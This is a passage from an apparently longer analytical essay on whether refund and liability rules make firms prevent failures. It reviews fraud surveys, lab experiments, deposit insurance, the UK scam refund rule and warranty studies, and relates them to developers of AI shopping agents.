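| More vigilant and informed about fraud | 2024 | 65% | 46% |
| Reassured they would get a refund next time | 2024 | 26% | 2% |
| Trust their own bank less | 2024 | 5% | 17% |
| Trust social media companies less | 2024 | 39% | 49% |
| Hesitate to buy from places they don't recognise | 2025 | 62% | 76% |

In contrast to the first row, the last row shows that refunded victims were less wary of unfamiliar sellers, though a majority remained wary. This could reflect carelessness or a return of ordinary confidence, which is one purpose of a refund. The share of victims who agreed that a full refund settled the matter also rose, from 41% in 2024 to 51% in 2025. The 2024 group was looking back over five years and the 2025 group over less than one, so the rise may be partly due to the change of sample.

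Many victims never use the cover they have. In the 2025 survey, 49% of those who got no refund had not tried to get one, most often because they didn't realise it was possible. The covered fraction c in the pressure model can therefore be much smaller than the rules suggest.

To test this directly for AI, researchers could promise refunds to a random half of a shopping agent's users and count how many in each half approve a basket without reading it. Fraud surveys are a poor substitute because a fraud victim has dealt with a criminal and may feel ashamed even after getting the money back, whereas a shopper who is careless with an agent risks an ordinary mistake.

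### Sellers in laboratory markets

The evidence on suppliers is better, because experimenters can change what a failure costs suppliers and observe how they respond. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports on experimental markets with 936 students. A credence good is a good or service, such as a car repair, whose buyer cannot tell what was needed. An AI agent's purchases are often credence goods too.

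Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who traded over 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had an even chance of needing a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller knew which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. A treatment that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. A seller could therefore save 4 points, or €1, by giving the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one. Buyers who stayed out of the market received a small fixed payment.

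Dulleck and colleagues separately varied whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation) and whether sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem (liability).

| Market | Buyers who traded | Cheap treatment when the buyer needed the expensive one | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sellers, no liability | 45% | 53% | 18% |
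| Recognisable sellers, no liability | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Recognisable sellers that buyers choose between, no liability | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Anonymous sellers, liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Buyers reacted to bad treatment. In the markets without liability or reputation, 57% of them traded again in the round after a good treatment, but only 32% did so after a bad one. Yet letting buyers identify the seller responsible did not make sellers treat them better, partly because buyers who needed the cheap treatment could not tell whether the seller had cheated. Sellers' reputations were therefore based on incomplete information. The lack of improvement is some evidence against Polinsky and Shavell's view that customers' reactions supply most of the pressure for safety.

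Reputation reduced bad treatment more when buyers had better information. In another set of markets, sellers could charge only for the treatment they had given. The rate of bad treatment in those markets was 60% when buyers could neither recognise sellers nor choose between them, and 36% when they could do both. An agent's log could give users similar information, if they can read it.

"Liability" in this experiment is a rule that makes bad treatment impossible. Sellers did not pay compensation, so the experiment did not observe whether they would take more care to avoid paying it. It shows how much harm remained despite reputation, but it cannot show how large a refund would have been needed to remove that harm. Liability did not make sellers honest about prices either, and when they gave the cheap treatment they still charged for the expensive one 75% of the time.

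*Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) tests something closer to refunds. Its 308 subjects first earned 750 points each by counting zeros in tables. Half then acted as possible injurers, who could spend up to 240 points to reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to as low as 20%. If an accident happened, another subject lost 300 points. Depending on the treatment, the injurer then paid nothing, 270 points to the victim, or 270 points to a charity.

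With these odds, an injurer who cared only about their own expected points would spend nothing in the first case and 45 points in either of the others. In practice, injurers spent significantly more on care when they had to pay than when they did not. This supports the claim that a higher pass-through share produces more prevention. They also spent about 25% more when the money went to the victim than when it went to charity, though the cost to them was the same.

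The extra 25% may not hold in other settings. Baumann and colleagues cite one experiment in which it made no significant difference whether the injured party received the payment, and another in which a fine seemed to deter lying better than compensation once the game was repeated. The effect of having to pay at all is the more useful finding because it depends less on how subjects feel about each other.

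These experiments are informative about the direction of a company's response, but much less so about its size, because a large AI company faces different decisions from a student spending a few euros. The injurers saw a table showing exactly how much each point of care would reduce the risk. A developer has to commit engineers for months without knowing whether the fix will work, and the people who decide on that work rarely control the budget that pays for refunds. Companies can also do things the experimenters ruled out, such as disputing claims, rewriting the terms or withdrawing the product from risky customers. But a company with thousands of claims can calculate its losses far better than a student can, so its response to money could be stronger.

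### Repair shops that expect an insurer to pay

In a field experiment reported in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016), undercover customers took computers to repair shops, some of which learned that an insurer would reimburse the bill. The average repair cost about €70 without insurance and over 80% more with it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and from charging for too many hours.

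Kerschbamer and colleagues also surveyed repair shops about why shops treat insured customers worse. The main explanation was that these customers care less about keeping costs down, because someone else is paying. Suppliers behaved worse because they expected covered customers to stop monitoring costs.

Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes an experiment in which 61 Austrian shops were given computers with the same fault, a bad memory module. The shops padded the bills of insured customers, but there was no sign that they diagnosed the fault less accurately, since the few that advised replacing the whole machine were spread evenly between the insured and uninsured groups. The shops earned more from every extra part, whereas a developer earns nothing extra when its agent books the wrong hotel. The nearest equivalent would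 be a provider that charges by the hour or by the task and lets its agent run up a larger bill when an insurer will pay it.

### When a payment becomes a price

The experiments so far suggest that making suppliers pay leads them to take more care. The best-known evidence that it could do the opposite comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

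| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In "A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), late pickups roughly doubled at Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for them, and stayed high after the fine ended. If developers behaved like these parents, having to refund users might make them worry less about failures.

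The title suggests that parents stopped feeling guilty and began buying extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to another explanation, which is that the contract had never stated what would happen to parents who came late. Parents who feared an unknown penalty, such as losing their child's place, limited their lateness. From the fine, they learned that the worst outcome was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour. They still knew this after the centres withdrew the fine, which would explain why lateness didn't fall.

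A developer could learn something similar from a refund pledge. Before the pledge, a serious failure might lead to a lawsuit, a scandal or nothing at all. Afterwards, the developer pays a fixed refund, such as the price of a hotel room. This weakens the pressure to fix failures only if the refund is smaller than the threat it replaces. Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that a very large fine would have stopped parents from arriving late.

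Other researchers have questioned whether the study happened quite as described. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown finds it odd that the number of children at each centre never changes. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre.

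Gneezy and Rustichini responded to Rubinstein with *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which followed ten centres for 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. The managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, most of all among families that had often been late before, and rose further once the fine ended. This answers some of the doubts, but it is a short draft by the same two researchers. In online surveys that described the day-care situation to other people, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual, but answers about a hypothetical fine are not strong evidence against the behaviour observed in the centres.

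Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid subjects in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner, either with a small sum or in proportion to that work, did not change average performance. But subjects who generally cared about others did less of the work when they could pay the partner instead, while more selfish subjects did more. When the payment went to the experimenter, the first group became more reliable, apparently because they could no longer see the payment as a fair exchange.

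This seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues, whose injurers took more care when the victim received the money. The results may differ because those injurers could only reduce the risk of an accident, while a subject who skipped the task let the partner down on purpose. A developer that knows about a fault and leaves it in place is more like the subject who skipped the task, so paying for the damage might feel like permission to leave the fault unfixed.

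Calling a payment a price doesn't always make behavior worse. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), subjects could take money from another person. A fee paid beforehand reduced the amount they took, but an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. If companies reacted the same way, collateral posted before a job might restrain a provider more than an equal bill after a failure.

A profit-seeking company probably resembles the selfish subjects, who treated the payment as a cost to avoid, more than the generous ones. The danger of crowding out a sense of duty is therefore smaller with a large developer than with a parent, and it matters less than the size of the payment. Individual engineers may well have scruples, though, that a refund scheme could weaken.

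### Depositors who stopped watching their banks

Early deposit insurance in the United States can show what happens when customers have cover for years, which laboratory games cannot do because they last only an hour or two. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states set up schemes that promised to repay depositors if a bank failed. *Stealing Deposits* (Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski, 2019) compares insured and uninsured banks in the same area, which is possible because the laws covered only some of the banks in each state.

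They found that depositors had been restraining uninsured banks by withdrawing from those that took too much risk, and that insurance removed this restraint. When farm prices rose during the First World War, insured banks increased their risk of insolvency and competed hard for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. Insurance therefore had both of the feared effects, weaker pressure from customers and more risk-taking by suppliers, in a setting where real businesses and people's savings were at stake.

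This evidence is observational, and the states that adopted insurance may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their banks. The boom in farm prices also gave rural banks an unusual temptation to take risks. The arrangement resembles the worst case in the pressure model because member banks funded the schemes largely through levies based on deposits, so a reckless bank paid little more than a careful one of the same size.

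Fully insured depositors lose almost nothing when a bank fails, apart from some delay. A refunded user of an AI agent still has a spoilt holiday or has spent an afternoon arranging a return, and so has more reason to monitor the agent than a depositor has to monitor a bank. But depositors could read a bank's accounts before choosing it, while someone choosing between shopping agents may have no comparable record of how often each one fails.

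## Payment fraud before and after banks had to refund customers

The early deposit insurance schemes charged careful and reckless banks much the same. Payment law, by contrast, has sometimes made banks pay for losses that their customers used to bear. If paying for failures leads a firm to prevent them, fraud should be lower where banks have to refund customers for it.

### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

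In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson studied how criminals stole money through cash machines. American banks had to bear the cost of this fraud, while British banks could often leave it with the customer. Both countries' banks used similar technology, but British banks had higher fraud losses per head, as Moore recounts in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*. People still cite Anderson's comparison in arguments about who should pay for fraud.

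Anderson's *Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* describes the court cases behind the two approaches. In the United States, Dorothy Judd disputed $800 of cash-machine withdrawals. Citibank argued that its systems were secure, so she must be responsible, but the judge would not let the "testimony" of a machine automatically outweigh that of a credible witness. Federal rules now follow the same principle. In Britain, 2,000 customers sued 13 financial institutions over £2 million of disputed transactions. The banks' lawyers argued that the cases were too different to hear together and persuaded the court to split the action into separate small claims. Two years later, Andrew Stone went to prison for leading the crime wave behind the disputes.

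A bank that can avoid a refund by blaming its customer has little reason to find out how the money left the account, whereas a bank that has to refund the customer will pay again if it doesn't. This could explain the difference in losses, but the comparison is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Moore says which country's losses were higher but gives no amounts. The comparison also covers only two countries, so any other difference between them, such as policing or the way banks issued cards, could also be responsible.

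Later figures suggest the opposite. Around 2011, according to Anderson, the United States accounted for 27% of card transaction volume and 47% of card fraud. It had about 2.4 times as much fraud for the same volume as the rest of the world, despite strong protection for American cardholders. Anderson attributes this partly to competition, because card issuers were reluctant to decline a suspicious payment when the customer would just use another card. A firm that pays for fraud will still tolerate it if stopping it would cost more in lost business, and a card network competing for AI agents' purchases could tolerate the agents' mistakes for the same reason.

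Both countries also counted fraud poorly. The United States had no central fraud reporting when Anderson wrote. In *The Bank Fraud Resource Page*, Anderson complains that British police told fraud victims to go to their bank first, which kept cases out of the crime figures. If British banks in 1993 also left out losses that they blamed on customers, the gap between the countries was wider than reported.

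Moore extends the argument to newer crimes, using victims' reports to the FBI. In 2023 Americans reported losing $628 million to crimes such as card fraud and phishing, for which banks and other intermediaries usually bear the cost, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries usually do not. But the crimes also differ in other ways. Fake investments and fraudulent business emails make up about two-thirds of the $11.5 billion, and both can trick victims into approving very large payments. Victims whose bank has refunded them also have less reason to report the crime to the FBI.

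Moore's own experience illustrates the incentive better than his totals do. In April 2024 he approved a PayPal request for $789.99 that turned out to come from a scammer. He opened a dispute the next evening. PayPal closed it 18 minutes later because he had authorised the payment, and suggested that he contact the seller, who was the scammer. The payment took more than another day to clear, so a prompt call to his bank might have stopped it, but PayPal's messages that evening did not suggest one. PayPal had nothing to lose, and it asked only whether Moore had authorised the payment. Under that test, a shopper whose AI agent buys the wrong thing would also be refused a refund.

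### Card-network rules that move the loss

Card networks can shift losses to the less secure party by contract, without a change in the law, as they did with chip cards.

Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode, which ask online shoppers for a password, show how such a rule can go wrong. Merchants that adopted them got more favourable liability rules and the lower fees that normally apply when the cardholder is present. Anderson thinks these rewards made the system perhaps the most successful authentication protocol ever, despite what he considers a poor technical design. In many countries the loss from a disputed purchase then moved from the merchant to the cardholder. Banks told cardholders they must have been negligent if someone had used their password. The system also got people used to typing bank credentials into shopping sites, which helped criminals who set up fake ones.

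The networks rewarded merchants for adopting a particular tool, whether or not fraud fell. A similar rule for AI agents might free a developer from liability once its agent sends the network a record of what the customer confirmed. That rule would give developers a strong reason to send the record, but no reason to make the agent follow it more accurately.

### Britain's refund rule

Anderson observed that fraudsters prefer payments that settle quickly and cannot be reversed. Britain's Faster Payments system cut the time for a bank transfer from three days to almost nothing. By 2023, British consumers were losing £460 million a year to authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

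Many large banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code since 2019. Members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms outside it refunded only 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Under the code, the victim's bank generally paid the refund, and the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing, even though it had let the criminal, or someone acting for them, open it.

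The compulsory refunds that began on 7 October 2024 cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information. The bank that received the money then contributes half. The maximum compulsory refund is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it makes no deduction, a £10,000 scam costs each bank £5,000, while a £100,000 scam costs each bank £42,500 and the victim £15,000, unless a bank chooses to pay more.

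A bank can refuse a refund if the victim failed to meet a standard of caution through gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. The standard requires victims to consider clear warnings about the payment, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable requests for information and agree to a police report. The bank cannot apply the standard or the excess to someone whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or disputes with genuine sellers about poor goods.

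Splitting refunds evenly between the sending and receiving banks changed some banks' incentives more than others, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Incentives changed most for receiving banks, whose share of each refund rose from roughly nothing to half. Sending banks outside the voluntary code also went from paying little to paying half. But a bank that had been refunding 80% of its customers' losses by itself now paid less for each outgoing scam, because the receiving bank paid half the refund. Frontier Economics accepts that the rule might even have weakened such a bank's incentive to prevent scams.

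Before the British rule, receiving banks could have prevented some of the fraud losses that other firms paid for. Theirs was the closest position in payment fraud to that of an AI developer whose mistakes a card network refunds. The rule is therefore a rare chance to see what happens when a firm in that position has to start contributing to refunds.

### What happened to scams

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, commissioned the evaluation from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. Frontier Economics requested monthly data from 23 payment firms and carried out 25 interviews. It dated each scam by the day the victim sent the money, and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months would be comparable with earlier ones. It then fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

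Yₜ = α + β₁Tₜ + β₂Pₜ + summer terms + εₜ

Yₜ is the value of scams in month t, and α is its average level from April to December 2023. Tₜ equals one from January to September 2024, when firms knew the final rule and were preparing for it. Pₜ equals one from October 2024 onwards. The summer terms allow for the rise in scams every June to September, and εₜ is the variation the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The main estimate, β₂, is about −£6.1 million a month, which means scam value was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The fall was larger relative to the money sent through Faster Payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

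The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose to 44,600 by June 2025, higher than at any point in 2023. Most of the growth was in purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Some firms said that after they tightened controls on large payments, criminals got victims to send several smaller ones. One firm called prevention of small, one-off purchase scams "almost non-existent", because such payments look normal and checking them all would overwhelm its staff. Many of an AI agent's mistakes will also be small purchases that look normal, so a card network may be least able to catch the most common errors.

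Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud and the rest on running the refund system. The total they paid in refunds did not change, because victims got back a larger share of their losses (65%, up from 54%) but lost less overall. Frontier Economics subtracts the extra costs from the £73 million and gets a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

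### Whether the rule caused the fall

The Payment Systems Regulator says that losses fell "due to the policy". Frontier Economics says more cautiously that the rule was at least part of the reason. The equation shows that scam value was lower after October 2024, but it cannot establish why. Every firm came under the rule on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the data cover only one year of the rule. Other things changed too. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after refunds became compulsory, a new law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. A service that checks whether the name on a payment matches the account also expanded that month, though the largest banks had used it since 2020.

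The estimate depends somewhat on when firms began to prepare. The monthly fall would be £7.0 million if preparation started three months earlier than Frontier Economics assumed, and £5.5 million if it started three months later. Scams might also have grown without the rule, since online payments were growing and criminals were getting better AI tools. The rule would then have prevented more than the £73 million, but nobody can say how much more.

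The main evidence for a causal effect is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most.

| Change in fraud as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming scam money | Down 52% to 94% | Down 23% at most, with no fall at some firms |
| Outgoing scam money | Down 43% to 88% | From down 36% to up 64% |

Firms with a lot of fraud stood to lose most from compulsory refunds, so this is the pattern the rule should produce, but other causes would produce it too. A firm that had an unusually bad nine months in 2023 would probably have done better in the next period even without the rule. Firms with weak controls could also make cheap improvements that others had made years before, and regulators were already pressing them to do so. Chance alone is unlikely to explain cuts of more than half at all five firms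 with the highest incoming rates, but it could account for part of them.

The interviews help separate these explanations. One large bank that already refunded victims said the rule had not fundamentally changed its work on outgoing scams, because it had always had a financial reason to stop them. But it had introduced a new system to monitor incoming payments, and said the even split had given it "more ammunition" when arguing internally for the funding. It said that without the rule, it would not have made major changes to that work while another large programme was under way. The bank faced the same criminals and the same economy for both incoming and outgoing payments, but it changed its work mainly where its liability had changed.

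One firm outside the voluntary code had expected its losses to rise from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million a year, and its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls. The firm built new detection models and a way to hold risky payments for investigation, and described its financial exposure as "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. A firm's own forecast is a poor baseline, and other firms said they would have spent the money anyway to protect customers. Still, the firms agreed on which work the rule accelerated, and I would expect their accounts to vary more if they were just telling the regulator's consultants what they wanted to hear.

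The rule therefore probably caused some of the fall, but the 21% figure doesn't show how much. The result for receiving banks matters most to the wider question, because they could already stop some of the fraud, and at least some of them worked harder at it once they had to share the cost of refunds.

### Publishing the figures had less effect

The regulator had already tried to use firms' reputations to push them to prevent fraud. From October 2023 it published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups, and some figures for smaller firms that received a lot of scam money. If customers moved to safer banks, or firms feared they would, publication should have led to better controls without changing who paid for fraud.

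There is little sign that it did. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed discussed the figures only when prompted, and they mainly described them as a way to compare their firm with others. Data on account switching gave no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. A few smaller firms did worry about bad press or attention from regulators, so publication had some effect. The figures also came out late. Those for 2024 appeared only in February 2026, by which time a firm's controls could be quite different.

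This counts against relying on customers to press companies to fix failures, at least when customers have to look up a failure rate and act on it before they experience a failure themselves. They might respond more to their own bad experience, or to a scandal like those involving Tylenol and Audi.

### Why reported claims rose

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that domestic consumer scams over Faster Payments rose by 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. If someone put money into a fake investment in 2023 and discovered the scam in 2025, the loss would add to UK Finance's 2025 total, although the payment predates the rule. Victims of investment scams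 may take up to 18 months on average to report them.

The same delay makes the evaluation incomplete. The six-month limit captured about 80% of scam value in 2023, and much of the rest came from slow, expensive scams. Frontier Economics could not measure the trend in investment scams, though they had made up 29% of scam value in April 2023. Frontier suggests that the total reduction would be £91 million a year if the missing scams fell as much as the others. Banks have a strong reason to stop large scams, but victims who have trusted a scammer for months are the hardest to talk out of a payment.

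Slow investment scams probably do not explain the whole difference. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by the date of the claim, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures without investment scams rose by 21% over the same period. The two sets of data therefore agree, and claims grew even with the slowest type of scam excluded. Romance scams, which also take time to surface, and the increase in purchase scams during 2025 may account for some of the growth. Part of the early fall in scam value may also have been temporary.

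More recent data do not settle this. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the rule began, although the number of refundable claims was 6% lower than two quarters earlier. Its figures include only payments made since October 2024, so slow and expensive scams have been entering them gradually. That would raise the average refund even if fraud were steady, but a return of large scams would raise it too.

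### Where the fraud may have gone

Criminals who find one type of payment blocked can try another, and scams grew in three types that the refund rule does not cover. Losses to scams that sent money abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Scams between two accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though most were small.

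The timing fits displacement best for international payments. Cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the regulator settled the rule, and their value dipped slightly after it took effect. Many firms also included them in the data behind the 21% estimate, so adding the whole increase to the bill would count some of it twice. Fraud using a stolen card or password without the victim's involvement barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025.

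Most interviewees thought that criminals had moved at least some of their activity elsewhere. Nobody knows how much of the £39 million increase in international scams the rule caused. Frontier Economics works out what would follow if the rule caused the whole increase.

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | 73 |
| Further fall, if slower scams followed the same pattern | 18 |
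| Extra costs to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit | −4 to 8 |

On these assumptions, the rule's benefits roughly equal its costs. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule and because the table leaves out the value of the distress that victims avoided. That is reasonable, but Frontier could not estimate the size of either effect. There is a stronger case that firms responded to the rule than that the country gained much from it in the first year.

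### Whether customers became careless

Opponents of compulsory refunds had predicted that customers would stop taking care. Refused claims are a bad measure of whether they did. The regulator points out that banks have refused very few claims for lack of caution, about 3% by value according to Frontier Economics. But to refuse a claim on this ground, a bank has to show gross negligence, which firms said was difficult even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used this standard to refuse more than a quarter of cases, while others never used it. Nobody recorded such refusals in the same way before October 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 3%.

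The low awareness found in the victim surveys also makes this a weak test of whether refunds make customers careless, because a customer who wrongly expects to bear a loss will still take care to avoid it. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy. People can also misjudge protection they have had for years. Becker, Hutchings and colleagues (2016) found in *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* that Americans assumed their banks' terms were harsher than they were.

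Some of the British evidence hints that customers became less careful. Firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness would show up first in small purchases from strangers. One gave the example of a buyer who doesn't check a seller of expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace because the bank will refund the money. Purchase scams also grew more in number than any other type, by more than 10% after the rule took effect. But criminals turning to smaller payments would produce the same growth. Repeat claims, another possible sign of carelessness, rose no faster than before. The rise in purchase scams is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, but it is a reason not to treat the low refusal rate as proof that customers are as careful as ever.

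False claims are a related risk. Claims that banks rejected because they had established that the customer was lying made up only 0.5% of all claims by value. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but a handful of firms accounted for the whole increase. An AI agent's log could make some lies easier to catch, since it would record what the customer had asked for.

### Stopping fraud and fixing a product

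Banks can only intercept fraud that others commit, and they have to keep doing so as the criminals adapt. One firm needed to send its investigators 207% more alerts to prevent 193% more fraud by value. An AI developer can instead change the system that makes the mistakes. If it corrects how an agent reads dates, it prevents that error in every later purchase without anyone having to review them.

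The British rule also left out online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, which contribute nothing to refunds even though about 69% of APP scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on them. The regulator is still calling on technology and telecoms companies to do more. Similarly, if a card network and a shopping site shared the cost of an AI agent's errors, both might become better at catching them, but the developer would contribute nothing.

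Displacement would also work differently, because a faulty agent does not look for a payment route with weaker checks, as a criminal does. A developer's fix should therefore hold up better than a bank's new control. But developers choose which faults to work on, and a refund scheme would draw their attention to the ones it covers. Several payment firms said that concentrating on refundable scams had diverted staff and money from other kinds of fraud. A developer that paid only for clear departures from an instruction might likewise neglect errors of taste and judgement, which American Express may refuse to refund.

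## Warranties and product reliability: studies of contracts and claims

A manufacturer that repairs a product under warranty can also remove the cause of the failure, unlike a bank that refunds a fraud victim. If paying for failures leads companies to remove their causes, studies of warranties should show it. But companies choose what warranties to offer, and a company whose products rarely fail can offer a long warranty at little cost. Finding that products with long warranties are reliable is therefore weak evidence that the warranties made them reliable.

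### Why a company would promise to pay

Economists have three main explanations for warranties, which Wehrt (1998) reviews in *Warranties*. The simplest is insurance. A buyer who would struggle to replace a broken fridge will pay a little more for one that comes with free repairs, and a company that sells thousands of fridges can bear the risk more easily. On this explanation, a fridge with a warranty doesn't have to be any better than one without, and buyers might even want more cover for products that often break.

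A warranty can also be a signal of quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that firms will use whatever tools they have to inform buyers, and a warranty is more believable than an advert because a company with bad products has to pay out more often. Suppose one company makes a drill for $100 and 5% of its drills fail, while a rival makes one for $90 and 20% fail. Each failure costs the buyer $100. Buyers who can't tell the drills apart will choose the cheaper one. If both companies promise full compensation, the reliable drill costs $105 to make and cover, and the other costs $110. The reliable maker can now charge less. In general, a full warranty gives it this advantage when

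extra cost of making the better product < difference in failure rates × loss per failure

Under the incentive explanation, a warranty leads the maker to improve the product because each failure now costs the maker more. Products should therefore improve after their makers take on more of the cost of failures. Under the signalling explanation, the products with longer warranties would be the ones that were already reliable.

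Companies may not offer warranties when buyers underestimate how often a product fails, which is when warranties would do the most good. Wehrt considers buyers who believe that a product fails a third as often as it does. If 20% of drills fail, a full warranty costs the maker $20 per drill, but these buyers think it is worth less than $7. They will choose a cheaper drill without a warranty, so no company gains by offering one. Users who are unaware of an AI agent's mistakes would likewise see little value in a developer's promise to pay for them.

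*A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (Priest, 1981) builds on the incentive explanation by treating a warranty as a contract that assigns each precaution to the maker or the buyer, whichever can take it more cheaply. A fridge warranty might exclude a loose shelf, because the owner can put it back for much less than it costs to send a repairer. American Express's exclusion of requests for the "best" option would make sense for the same reason, since the user can easily be more specific. Priest also expects makers to exclude losses that vary greatly between buyers, because buyers with little at stake would otherwise pay for cover they don't need.

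Priest compared this theory with the terms of 62 product warranties from 1974 and thought it explained them better than the alternatives, including the theory that powerful manufacturers limit their obligations as far as they can. Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, agreed that the costs of prevention influence warranties but argued that Priest had not ruled out enough other explanations. For example, two-thirds of the warranties made the buyer pay to transport a faulty product to a service centre. Priest suggested that buyers who lived nearby would rather pay for transport than pay a higher price for the product. Whitford pointed out that the same clause discourages claims and saves the manufacturer the expense of opening more service centres. Some of those claims probably concern defects that the manufacturer could repair more cheaply than the buyer.

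A contract's wording alone cannot settle this disagreement. For example, American Express requires customers to try returning a purchase first, which could save everyone money or simply reduce the number of claims.

Wehrt adds that many failures can't be attributed cleanly to either the maker or the buyer. A car engine's reliability depends on both good engineering and careful driving, a situation that Cooper and Ross modelled as double moral hazard. Manufacturers often respond by giving longer warranties on parts that owners cannot reach, and by cancelling the warranty if the owner opens the product.

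### Aircraft engines

The strongest evidence that paying for failures makes a supplier prevent them comes from maintenance contracts for aircraft engines. Rolls-Royce uses two types. In a time-and-materials contract, the customer pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work. In a performance-based contract, which Rolls-Royce calls Power by the Hour, the customer pays a fee for each hour the aircraft flies and Rolls-Royce bears the cost of repairs, much like under a warranty.

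*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) uses Rolls-Royce's records of engine removals from July 2002 to July 2007. Mechanics remove an engine either for planned maintenance or because something has gone wrong. The main analysis covers 305 engines, owned by 48 customers, that had at least one unplanned removal. Of these, 240 had hourly contracts and 65 had time-and-materials contracts. Guajardo and colleagues measured reliability by dividing the hours each engine flew during the period by its number of unplanned removals.

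Engines with hourly contracts averaged 6,575 flying hours per unplanned removal, compared with 6,016 for the others. Adjusting for the engine's age, its planned maintenance and other recorded differences reduced the gap to 30 hours, too small to distinguish from zero. But customers choose their contracts, and those that expect to work their engines hard gain most from having Rolls-Royce pay for repairs. If such customers prefer hourly contracts, their engines would have failed more often anyway, and a simple comparison would hide any improvement in reliability from the contracts.

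Guajardo and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first estimated each engine's chance of having an hourly contract from the size and variety of the owner's fleet, whether the owner was American and how long the engine model had been on the market. An owner that chose an hourly contract when these facts pointed the other way probably had a reason missing from the data, such as unusually hard use. The second stage then included a correction for such hidden reasons:

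R = a + bX + δH + θλ + ε

R is the number of flying hours per unplanned removal, and X is the recorded characteristics of the engine and its owner. H is one for an hourly contract and zero otherwise, so δ is the effect of the contract. The constant is a, and ε is the unexplained variation. The correction λ comes from the first stage, which gives each engine a score k. The engine's estimated chance of having an hourly contract is Φ(k), the area under the standard normal curve up to k, and φ(k) is the curve's height at k. Then λ is φ(k)/Φ(k) for an engine with an hourly contract and −φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)) for any other.

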